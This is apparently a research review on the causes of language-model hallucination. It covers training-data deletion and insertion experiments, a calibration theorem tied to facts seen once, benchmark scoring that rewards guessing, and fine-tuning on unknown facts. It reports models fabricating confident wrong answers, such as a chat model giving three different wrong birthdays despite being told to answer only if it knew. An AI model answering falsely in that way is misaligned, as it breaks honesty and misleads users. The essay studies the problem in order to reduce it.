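Models might do worse on questions about obscure things because those questions are badly worded, or have several defensible answers of which the dataset records only one. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on questions from Natural Questions that five annotators had answered, treating four annotators' answers as correct and scoring the fifth against them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend in models. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because questions about rare facts tend to be simple and Wikipedia pages about obscure subjects are short.

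However, the annotators could read the Wikipedia page, while the models had to recall the answers. People answering from memory would presumably also do worse on questions about an obscure village than on questions about a capital city. The comparison therefore shows that the questions are clear and their recorded answers are sound, but not that rare facts are as easy to recall as common ones.

The same paper also gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and they too did best on the rare facts. This result is more useful because it compares models with themselves. Mallen and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved paragraph, outperformed unaided GPT-3 on their 4,000 least popular questions. The models could evidently interpret these questions and lacked only the information.

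Guessing is harder to exclude. An answer such as "London" appears in more documents than "Hubbard County" and is also a better guess for a model that doesn't know. But in Kandpal and colleagues' data, how often an answer appeared did not predict accuracy when the text rarely connected that answer to the subject. If guessing produced the whole trend, it should still have predicted accuracy in those cases.

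### Deleting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues avoided comparing different questions by testing whether a model gets the same question wrong once the documents relevant to it are removed from the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two models differed little on questions that had few.

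This result may not show that the missing documents were the cause, because the deletion also made the second model slightly worse overall, which could produce the same pattern. Well-known pairs of entities appear in so many documents that the deletion removed about 30% of C4, and the second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues responded by comparing the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. It would also lose the most accuracy on common facts, because the first model already got most of the rare ones wrong.

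The drop is probably too large to be explained entirely by general damage to the model. Kandpal and colleagues note that even a fivefold increase in training data usually improves accuracy only slightly, so removing 30% of the data should reduce it only slightly. A proper control would be a third model trained after deleting the same amount of text at random.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, which tested whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. They continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on several versions of a Persian corpus, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with five similar answers to choose from.

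| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences that mention no tested subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No Persian training | | 26.0% |

Deleting random text did no measurable harm, while deleting a similar amount of text about the subjects lowered the score by 14 points. The drop must therefore come from losing facts rather than text. The random deletion removed 8% of the corpus, though, so it can't show exactly how much damage a 30% cut would do.

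Deleting only the sentences that contain both subject and answer lowered accuracy by less than 7 points, about a third of what the model had gained from Persian training. The drop was probably small partly because the filter checks each sentence separately. If one sentence introduces Albert Einstein and the next says "He died in Princeton", the filter keeps both. Deleting every sentence about Einstein prevents this, but then the model never sees his name in Persian script and may fail to recognise it. Oji and colleagues put the names back in sentences that contained no useful facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28%, so unfamiliar names are probably not the main problem, although the repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy.

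### Editing a stretch of training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a much smaller intervention. They worked with the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training text, its order and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select facts that the model first answers correctly at a given checkpoint and continues to answer correctly later.
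2. Find the documents in the stretch of text just before that checkpoint that mention both subject and answer, such as France and Paris.
3. Replace them with unrelated documents, almost always of exactly the same length, from the next stretch.
4. Go back to the checkpoint before the edited text, retrain on it with the original settings and test the selected facts again.

The retrained model is trained on as much text as the original and for as many steps, which removes the main flaw in the C4 experiment. Nadkarni and colleagues did this at two points in each model's training, with 62 to 367 facts at a time. They repeated every run five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

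The team replaced the documents that mention both names, which made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell in all four cases, while accuracy on all other facts barely changed. Conversely, when the team moved relevant documents forward from the next stretch of text, the models answered more of those facts correctly sooner than they otherwise would have.

They also tested school and exam questions, many of which don't reduce to a pair of names. They used BM25, a keyword search method, to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. The table gives accuracy on facts that the model had just learned, with and without those documents, and on facts that it would normally learn in the next stretch of training.

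| Test | Parameters | Just learned, original text | Just learned, documents removed | Not yet learned, original text | Not yet learned, documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
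| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

Each question has four options, so always choosing the same one would score 25% to 28%. The team chose questions that the models were getting wrong, so the models start below that range on the facts they have not yet learned.

After Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mention both names, accuracy was still 31 to 67 points above the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, which was 17% to 44% of all documents.

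Relevant documents that the search missed could account for what remained, but irrelevant matches can't, because replacing them removes nothing useful. Nadkarni and colleagues searched for exact names, so they would have kept a page that says "the French capital" instead of "Paris". Gottesman and colleagues found that, for 66% to 80% of entities, their labelled mentions retrieved more relevant passages than searches by name did. The models had also been trained on earlier text, which Nadkarni and colleagues didn't edit, and may already have been close to learning the fact. They may also combine documents, learning from one that a stadium is in a certain town and from another that the town is in a certain country. Some test facts, such as that Ferrari makes the Ferrari 365, need no document about the subject because its name contains the answer.

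The retraining covered only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, early in pretraining. A model that doesn't learn a fact from the edited data may still learn it later in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that relevant documents affect *when* a model learns a fact, but it is weaker evidence of how they affect what the model knows at the end.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) followed models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters through the whole of pretraining. They inserted extra texts into the training data and chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the choice was random, the rare texts were no harder on average than the frequent ones. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the data, so they had little effect on the rest of training. Some of the texts were PopQA questions with their answers. With 100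 billion tokens of training data, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on these questions.

Memorising a quiz question with its answer is easier than learning a fact from ordinary prose. But Wei and colleagues also added biographies of invented people to the training data, and in one version the model saw paraphrases instead of exact copies. It could still supply details about these people when asked in new ways. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies.

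These experiments also show why no fixed number of documents makes a fact "known". The same number of copies left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

### Wrong answers or fabricated answers?

The experiments are good evidence that missing documents lower accuracy. They don't show that missing documents make models fabricate more, because almost none of them let a model decline to answer. Kandpal and colleagues' prompts contained four questions with answers and no example of abstaining. Oji, Nadkarni and their colleagues had models rank a fixed set of options. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" for any output that doesn't match the recorded answer.

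*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that told models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence and gave an example. Its 18,000 questions cover three groups of entities, ranked by popularity, which was measured by votes, views or the number of recorded facts. Each group accounts for a third of the total popularity, so the most popular group has few entities and the least popular has very many. The last column of the table shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate.

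| Model | Entities | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Most popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | Least popular | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B | Most popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | Least popular | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both answered far fewer questions correctly about obscure entities than about well-known ones. But GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities, because it declined to answer much more often. Llama 2 declined about as often for both and gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones. These are old models and the comparison is only a correlation, but it shows that rarer facts don't always come with more fabrication.

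The more recent *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma 59%, because Llama declined nearly a third of the questions and Gemma almost none. Gaps in knowledge limit how many questions a model can get right, but whether it declines the rest or answers them wrongly must depend on something else, and fine-tuning is an obvious candidate.

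Models also fabricate answers about well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues separated false answers that draw on something the model has learned about the subject from those that don't. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were false and unconnected to any such knowledge, and 1% were false but drew on it. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. About three in ten of the errors on the most popular subjects therefore came from associations the model had learned, and a shortage of text about the subject explains those errors poorly.

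## Must a model err on facts it saw only once?

A model can learn a fact from one mention, as Wei and colleagues found when they inserted single copies of quiz questions into pretraining data. A theorem nevertheless relates a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The theorem uses those facts to estimate how many others never appeared, and the errors it predicts are about the missing facts.

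In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first version of this result, which covers models that generate statements without a prompt. They and two co-authors extended it to questions and "I don't know" answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### Arbitrary facts and calibration

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples.

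The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear with that probability, on average, in text like the training data. This is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by giving every plausible statement the same probability, whether the statement is true or false.

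Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its prediction errors, so training should make that correction. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is only indirect evidence for the kind of calibration in the theorem, because the model was choosing between four letters rather than generating statements.

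### Estimating what the text left out

I. J. Good published the central idea in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next draw will be something not yet in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. This is because if we remove an item at random and treat it as the next draw, it is new compared with the rest only if it was the only one of its kind.

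Suppose the pretraining text states people's birthdays 100 million times. Ten million people's birthdays appear eight times each, and another 20 million people's appear once. The once-seen share is measured over statements, so it is 20% (over people, it would be two thirds). If birthday questions come from the same distribution as the text, about 20% of them will therefore concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The model can only guess at these, and a guess is right one time in 365. If it gives a date as often as the text does, it will get nearly 20% of all birthday questions wrong.

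The version of the theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes this precise:

error rate ≥ *S* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *S* is the once-seen share, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability, whatever the model's architecture or training algorithm.

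In the birthday example, *E* is 364, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must then get at least 18% of the questions wrong. With 1 million statements and the same share seen once, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with 100,000 there is no guaranteed minimum. These corrections are small only for very large data sets. The paper's summary leaves them out, and gives the result as a base model that should err on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once.

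The bound is also close to the best possible. The same paper describes a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the once-seen share. The model memorises every birthday in the text, including those that appear only once. For everyone else, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise names a random date, so all its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw.

### Why generating is harder than checking

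The proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are random plausible falsehoods. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is now the number of possible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise.

The classifier accepts a falsehood only if the language model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, so an accepted falsehood adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

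Now suppose that the classifier wrongly rejects true statements that make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model must also give about 20% of its total probability to statements below the cut-off. The true ones can't account for much of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. Nearly all of the 20% must go to falsehoods, which is again twice the classifier's error. Together, the two cases give

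error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements)/(number of falsehoods) − *δ*

The classifier can do no better than chance on birthdays that the text never gave. Training did not depend on those dates, so the proof can treat them as drawn at random after training. On average, the classifier gets half of that part of the test wrong. Doubling that half gives the full share of missing birthdays, which is about *S* by the Good-Turing estimate.

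### What escapes the bound

A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It abstains far more often than writers of ordinary text do, so it isn't calibrated and the bound doesn't apply to it. Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the writers did. Gao's argument about imitation has the same basis, since writers abstain when *they* lack a fact, not when the model does.

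The theorem also does not imply errors on facts that follow a learnable pattern or that the training text repeats. Country capitals are arbitrary, for example, but they all appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most academic papers also appear in several places online, such as indexes and their authors' web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title, a cause the theorem does not cover.

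The theorem doesn't cover failures to use stored facts either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports tests in which models had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description. The models often chose wrongly even though they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

The theorem makes several idealised assumptions: that the training data contains no errors, that its examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that questions come from that same distribution. Relaxing these would probably make errors more common, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern matters more. In the 2023 version, it includes a condition that no unseen statement is expected to be more common in real text than any other. In *Innovation* (2026), Das and Srivastava point out that without this condition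 the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus. They also distinguish whether a model must hallucinate at all from how often it must do so, and the once-seen share bears on the frequency.

### Why guessing survives later training

The theorem explains errors in base models. Developers could remove these errors in later training by teaching the model to abstain, but they have only partly succeeded. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

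Their second argument is that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

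The *Nature* version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

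They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty is 1 point, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but abstain if the penalty is 3 points, because answering would give 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

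To test the effect of such scoring, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, although at a penalty of zero the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

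Accuracy scores reward guessing as a matter of arithmetic, but it is less certain that this is why guessing persists. The experiment shows which methods look better under each scoring rule, but not that developers' use of accuracy scores made these models guess. Training models under different rewards would test this more directly.

### Do error rates follow the once-seen share?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the once-seen share directly. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the once-seen share increased from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to 50%.

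The trend is in the predicted direction, but its slope is only about half of what was predicted. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the models also became less calibrated as the once-seen share rose. Part of the trend may also arise because bigram models can join the start of one true record to the end of another wherever the two share an item, and a sample with more once-seen records has more distinct records to join.

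Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, varying the share of facts that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. A lower share again led to less hallucination. But the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and data sets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to calculate an exact hallucination rate.

They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model. The same late repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early.

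These rates come from text that the models generated without being asked a question, so a model could lower its rate by writing about the people whose facts it had learned best. That isn't possible when a user asks about a particular person. In the T5 experiment, errors on direct prompts for a fact stayed at about their level from before the repetition, whereas under ordinary training they kept falling.

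Poor calibration does not by itself reduce hallucination. Differentially private training, which adds noise to protect individual records, also makes models less calibrated, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that it increases hallucination. Repeating examples concentrates probability on facts in the training data, while the noise can spread probability to statements that never appeared there.

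The most recent test uses larger models and facts that do follow patterns. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to propose the formula of a material with given properties. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. On unseen materials from the same database, a higher share led to more hallucinated formulas but also more correct ones. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, new statements are almost never correct, but regularities in chemistry make some guesses better than others.

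The once-seen items in this experiment were combinations of elements rather than individual facts, so it tests a looser version of the idea. Calibration mattered here too. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the model on the same data three or five times, its calibration error grew with the once-seen share, and correct discoveries stopped rising.

None of these experiments measures the share of facts that appear only once in a real pretraining corpus and compares it with the error rate of the base model trained on that corpus. The deletion and insertion experiments are better evidence that missing documents cause wrong answers. The theorem adds a reason why a calibrated model will answer falsely about the missing facts instead of abstaining, even if its training data has no errors.

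The once-seen share indicates how much the text left out, but it doesn't itself cause errors. Duplicating every document would reduce the share to zero without adding any new birthdays. Collecting more text does add facts, but Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data the once-seen share stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

The bound therefore links errors to the distribution of facts in the training data, and it has no term for whether a base model already knew the answers in a fine-tuning set. Replacing answers the model knows with answers it doesn't know doesn't change how often the annotators abstain, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the swap would increase fabrication.

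## Does fine-tuning on unknown facts make a model less accurate?

Gekhman and colleagues directly tested whether fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model less accurate. They first used SliCK to label which facts the base model, PaLM 2-S, knew. They then fine-tuned it on many sets of equal size, each with a different share of Unknown facts in place of known ones, and tested it on new questions.

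### One model, many mixtures

EntityQuestions covers 24 relations, or types of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a band's record label. Gekhman and colleagues drew 12 at random for training and the main test. They reserved the other 12 to test whether any loss of accuracy would extend to other relations, but dropped five that were too close to the training relations. For example, a question about where someone died may draw on the same knowledge as one about where they were born. The remaining seven include who founded a company and who wrote a book.

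Every training set had 6,142 questions, with the same share for each relation, such as birthplace, so sets with more Unknown facts didn't also have more questions about a particular relation. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The team also recorded results when accuracy on a separate development set was highest, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Ending training at that point is called early stopping, a standard guard against overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

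The model learned Unknown answers much more slowly than Known ones. At the early-stopping point, it could answer most of the Known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it later learned the rest, its accuracy on test questions fell.

A larger share of Unknown facts meant lower accuracy at every length of training. But in a set of fixed size, more Unknown facts also means fewer Known ones, and the lower accuracy might have come from that shortage. To test this, the team removed the Unknown questions from each set and retrained on the rest. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the Known questions alone, by a margin proportional to the Unknown share. The models trained only on Known questions lost very little accuracy between early stopping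 and 50 epochs, so removing the Unknown questions prevented most of the drop that came with longer training.

Deleting questions also shortens training, since half as many questions means half as many updates in 50 epochs, and this alone could have protected the models' accuracy. But the team also trained models on full-size sets drawn from a single SliCK category, and those trained on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts lost at most half a percentage point. The table gives accuracy in per cent at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

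| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| All four, in their natural proportions | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

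When fine-tuned only on Unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. That drop lowered overall accuracy by 9.4 points, even though HighlyKnown questions make up less than a quarter of the test. Additional errors on MaybeKnown questions lowered it by another 4.2 points, while small gains on the other two categories raised it by 1.9.

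The best training facts were MaybeKnown ones, which the base model got right only some of the time. Training on them instead of HighlyKnown facts, which the model got right every time, raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by about 10 points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. Perhaps the model has little left to learn from HighlyKnown facts. The natural mixture did equally well with early stopping, so a training set seems to need only some MaybeKnown facts.

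### Training on partly known facts

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, followed up on this result by fine-tuning two newer models on MaybeKnown facts alone. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for LLaMA3-8B.

They then ran SliCK again to see which facts had changed category. Of the 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown to Qwen2, 3,952 had slipped to MaybeKnown and 3,192 had fallen further. SliCK relies on random sampling, so some facts change category even when the model hasn't changed. When the team retested the model without fine-tuning, about 3,200 HighlyKnown facts slipped to MaybeKnown, but none fell further. Most of the slips to MaybeKnown may therefore be noise, while the larger drops are a real loss of about 9% of the facts Qwen2 had known best.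 LLaMA3 lost only about 1% this way.

Some of the gains were real too. In Qwen2, about 3,600 facts that were not in the training data rose from the bottom two categories to HighlyKnown, while no fact did so in the retest. A second round of training, on the facts that were now MaybeKnown and a sample of HighlyKnown ones, added only 0.8 points for Qwen2 and 0.4 for LLaMA3.

Long training can lower accuracy even when the training set contains no Unknown facts. Qwen2's accuracy peaked at 33.0% and fell to 30.5% in a 25-epoch run on such data, but PaLM lost only 0.4 points in 50 epochs on the same kind of data. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2 with a different method and a much higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which may explain the difference.

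### What the regression adds

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts test accuracy from how much of the training set the model has learned so far:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

The formula has an R² of 0.86, so it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If a training set is half Known and half Unknown, and the model has learned all of it, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4%. The team reports 38.8% for this set after 50 epochs.

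| Training set | Stage | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Unknown | Early stopping | At most 40.6 | 43.0 |
| Half Unknown | 50 epochs | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| All Unknown | Early stopping | At most 36.9 | 37.5 |
| All Unknown | 50 epochs | 28.6 | 25.8 |

(The early-stopping predictions are upper limits because they assume that the model has learned every Known example and no Unknown ones.)

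For the half-Unknown set, the formula's predictions are about 2.4 points too low at both stages, so the predicted fall between them is nearly right. A single line fitted to many runs can easily miss one run's accuracy by that much. The error for the all-Unknown set matters more, because there the prediction is too high. After 50 epochs, moving from half to all Unknown examples lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the formula predicts a drop of about 8. The harm seems to grow faster as the last Known examples disappear, which a straight line can't represent.

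The high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks. The data points are measurements taken after every epoch of every run, and each epoch starts from the previous epoch's final weights. If a run goes badly, dozens of its points will be low together, so 50 epochs of one run are closer to one observation than to 50. Many other things also change steadily during a run, such as the number of updates and how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Any of them would correlate with falling accuracy, even if it didn't cause the fall.

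### Cause, correlation and fabrication

The mixtures and the deletions are interventions. The researchers decided what the model trained on, so their results show that replacing Known facts with Unknown ones lowered this model's accuracy, and that including Unknown facts did harm if training went on long enough. The regression is different, because nobody set the number of Unknown facts that the model had learned by a given epoch. That number is an outcome of training, just as accuracy is. This explains the cautious wording of Gekhman and colleagues, who describe learning from Unknown examples as "linearly correlated" with hallucination. (Their abstract is bolder and says that such examples "linearly increase" it.)

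Even the interventions don't show which property of Unknown facts makes the model less accurate. The researchers couldn't assign facts to the Unknown group at random, and Unknown facts are probably also more obscure.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by controlling what the model knew. They invented 3,000 people and gave each one a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, half of whom they reserved for testing, and left out the remaining 1,000 people. Known and unknown people therefore differed only in whether the model was trained on their biographies at this stage.

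They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the people it knew. In further runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. When they did this for birth years, accuracy on the birth years of held-out known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most 3 points. Doing the same for each of the other attributes gave similar results. The unknown people were no more obscure than the known ones, so obscurity can't explain the drop.

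In one sense, these lower scores do mean more fabrication, because the PaLM model trained on the half-Unknown set answered every question. Models answer questions about Unknown facts incorrectly whatever the training set, so almost all the difference between their scores comes from facts that the base model knew. The team therefore defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that was Known before fine-tuning. This definition covers both facts that the model has forgotten and facts that it still stores but fails to produce.

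The fall in accuracy shows that the models became worse at producing known facts, but these experiments don't test whether a model answers when it should decline. The models already answered nearly all the Unknown questions wrong and never abstained, so fabrication about those facts could hardly rise. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" gave the models a way to decline, but that is a different intervention.

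### Do the errors spread to other kinds of fact?

Training on Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on questions about the seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained relations. In the regression for these questions, the coefficient was +3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it less accurate about who founded a company.

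The team takes this as a sign that the model has learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support, which would naturally carry over to new kinds of question. This behaviour would have to be stronger than the one in Gao's argument, because a model that only learns never to say "I don't know" should still give the right answer when it has one. To get HighlyKnown facts wrong, the model must have learned to answer without using its knowledge.

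Alternatively, storing thousands of new facts may have disturbed the weights that hold old ones, without teaching the model any such habit. This would also lower accuracy on unseen relations, and the drop would be smaller there, as observed, if the disturbance were worst among similar facts. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage depends on what the new names look like, which favours the disturbance explanation.

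### Popular and obscure facts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose how a model could learn to ignore its knowledge. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person or take a shortcut and name a common occupation, such as actor. They argue that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts makes the shortcut more likely.

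They prove this for a very simple transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It answers by dividing its attention between two tokens, one for the subject of the question and one for the type of question. Each training example changes the attention in proportion to

(relevance of the subject) − (relevance of the question type)

where a token's relevance is how far the information stored for it points towards the right answer. If the model has stored a fact well, the difference is positive and attention moves towards the subject. If it has stored the fact poorly, the difference is negative and attention moves towards the question type. The same question-type token appears in every question about an occupation, so the shift also reduces attention to people whose occupations the model knows. Strongly stored facts can survive a large shift, and weaker ones go wrong first.

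The team tested this on a real model, Llama-7B, using two training sets of PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. In both sets, the answer to every question was the USA, soccer or actor. The questions in one set were about popular subjects such as Chrysler, and those in the other were about obscure ones. The test used only questions with other answers, so the shortcut would always fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, compared with 20.1% before fine-tuning. As the theory predicts, the model trained on obscure subjects attended less to the words that named the subject.

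The two PopQA sets had the same answers, which rules out a simpler explanation called Frequency Shock. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) described this effect in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*. They found that fine-tuned models give rare answers from the training set too often, and give common answers too rarely if those answers appeared too few times in training. Frequency Shock could outweigh the benefits of fine-tuning, but it should affect both PopQA sets equally.

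The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as the test included less popular ones. A match between the training set and the test can't explain this pattern, because then training on obscure subjects should help most with obscure questions. PaLM's results at early stopping look similar. Training on Unknown instead of MaybeKnown facts lowered accuracy by 3 points on HighlyKnown questions and 17 points on MaybeKnown ones.

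Ghosal and colleagues also found the effect in a simulation in which the model had seen every fact during pretraining and could still recall it in its original form. Training on a fact the model has already seen can therefore reduce accuracy if the model has stored it weakly, which fits PaLM's drop in accuracy after training on WeaklyKnown facts. The gap between popular and obscure training facts shrank with longer pretraining.

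Fine-tuning on the better-known half of the training data gave higher accuracy on ordinary sets of questions than fine-tuning on the lesser-known half, by about 4 points on EntityQuestions, 6 on PopQA and 7 on history questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. A random half worked nearly as well as the better-known half, so a moderate number of popular facts seems to offset the effect of the obscure ones.

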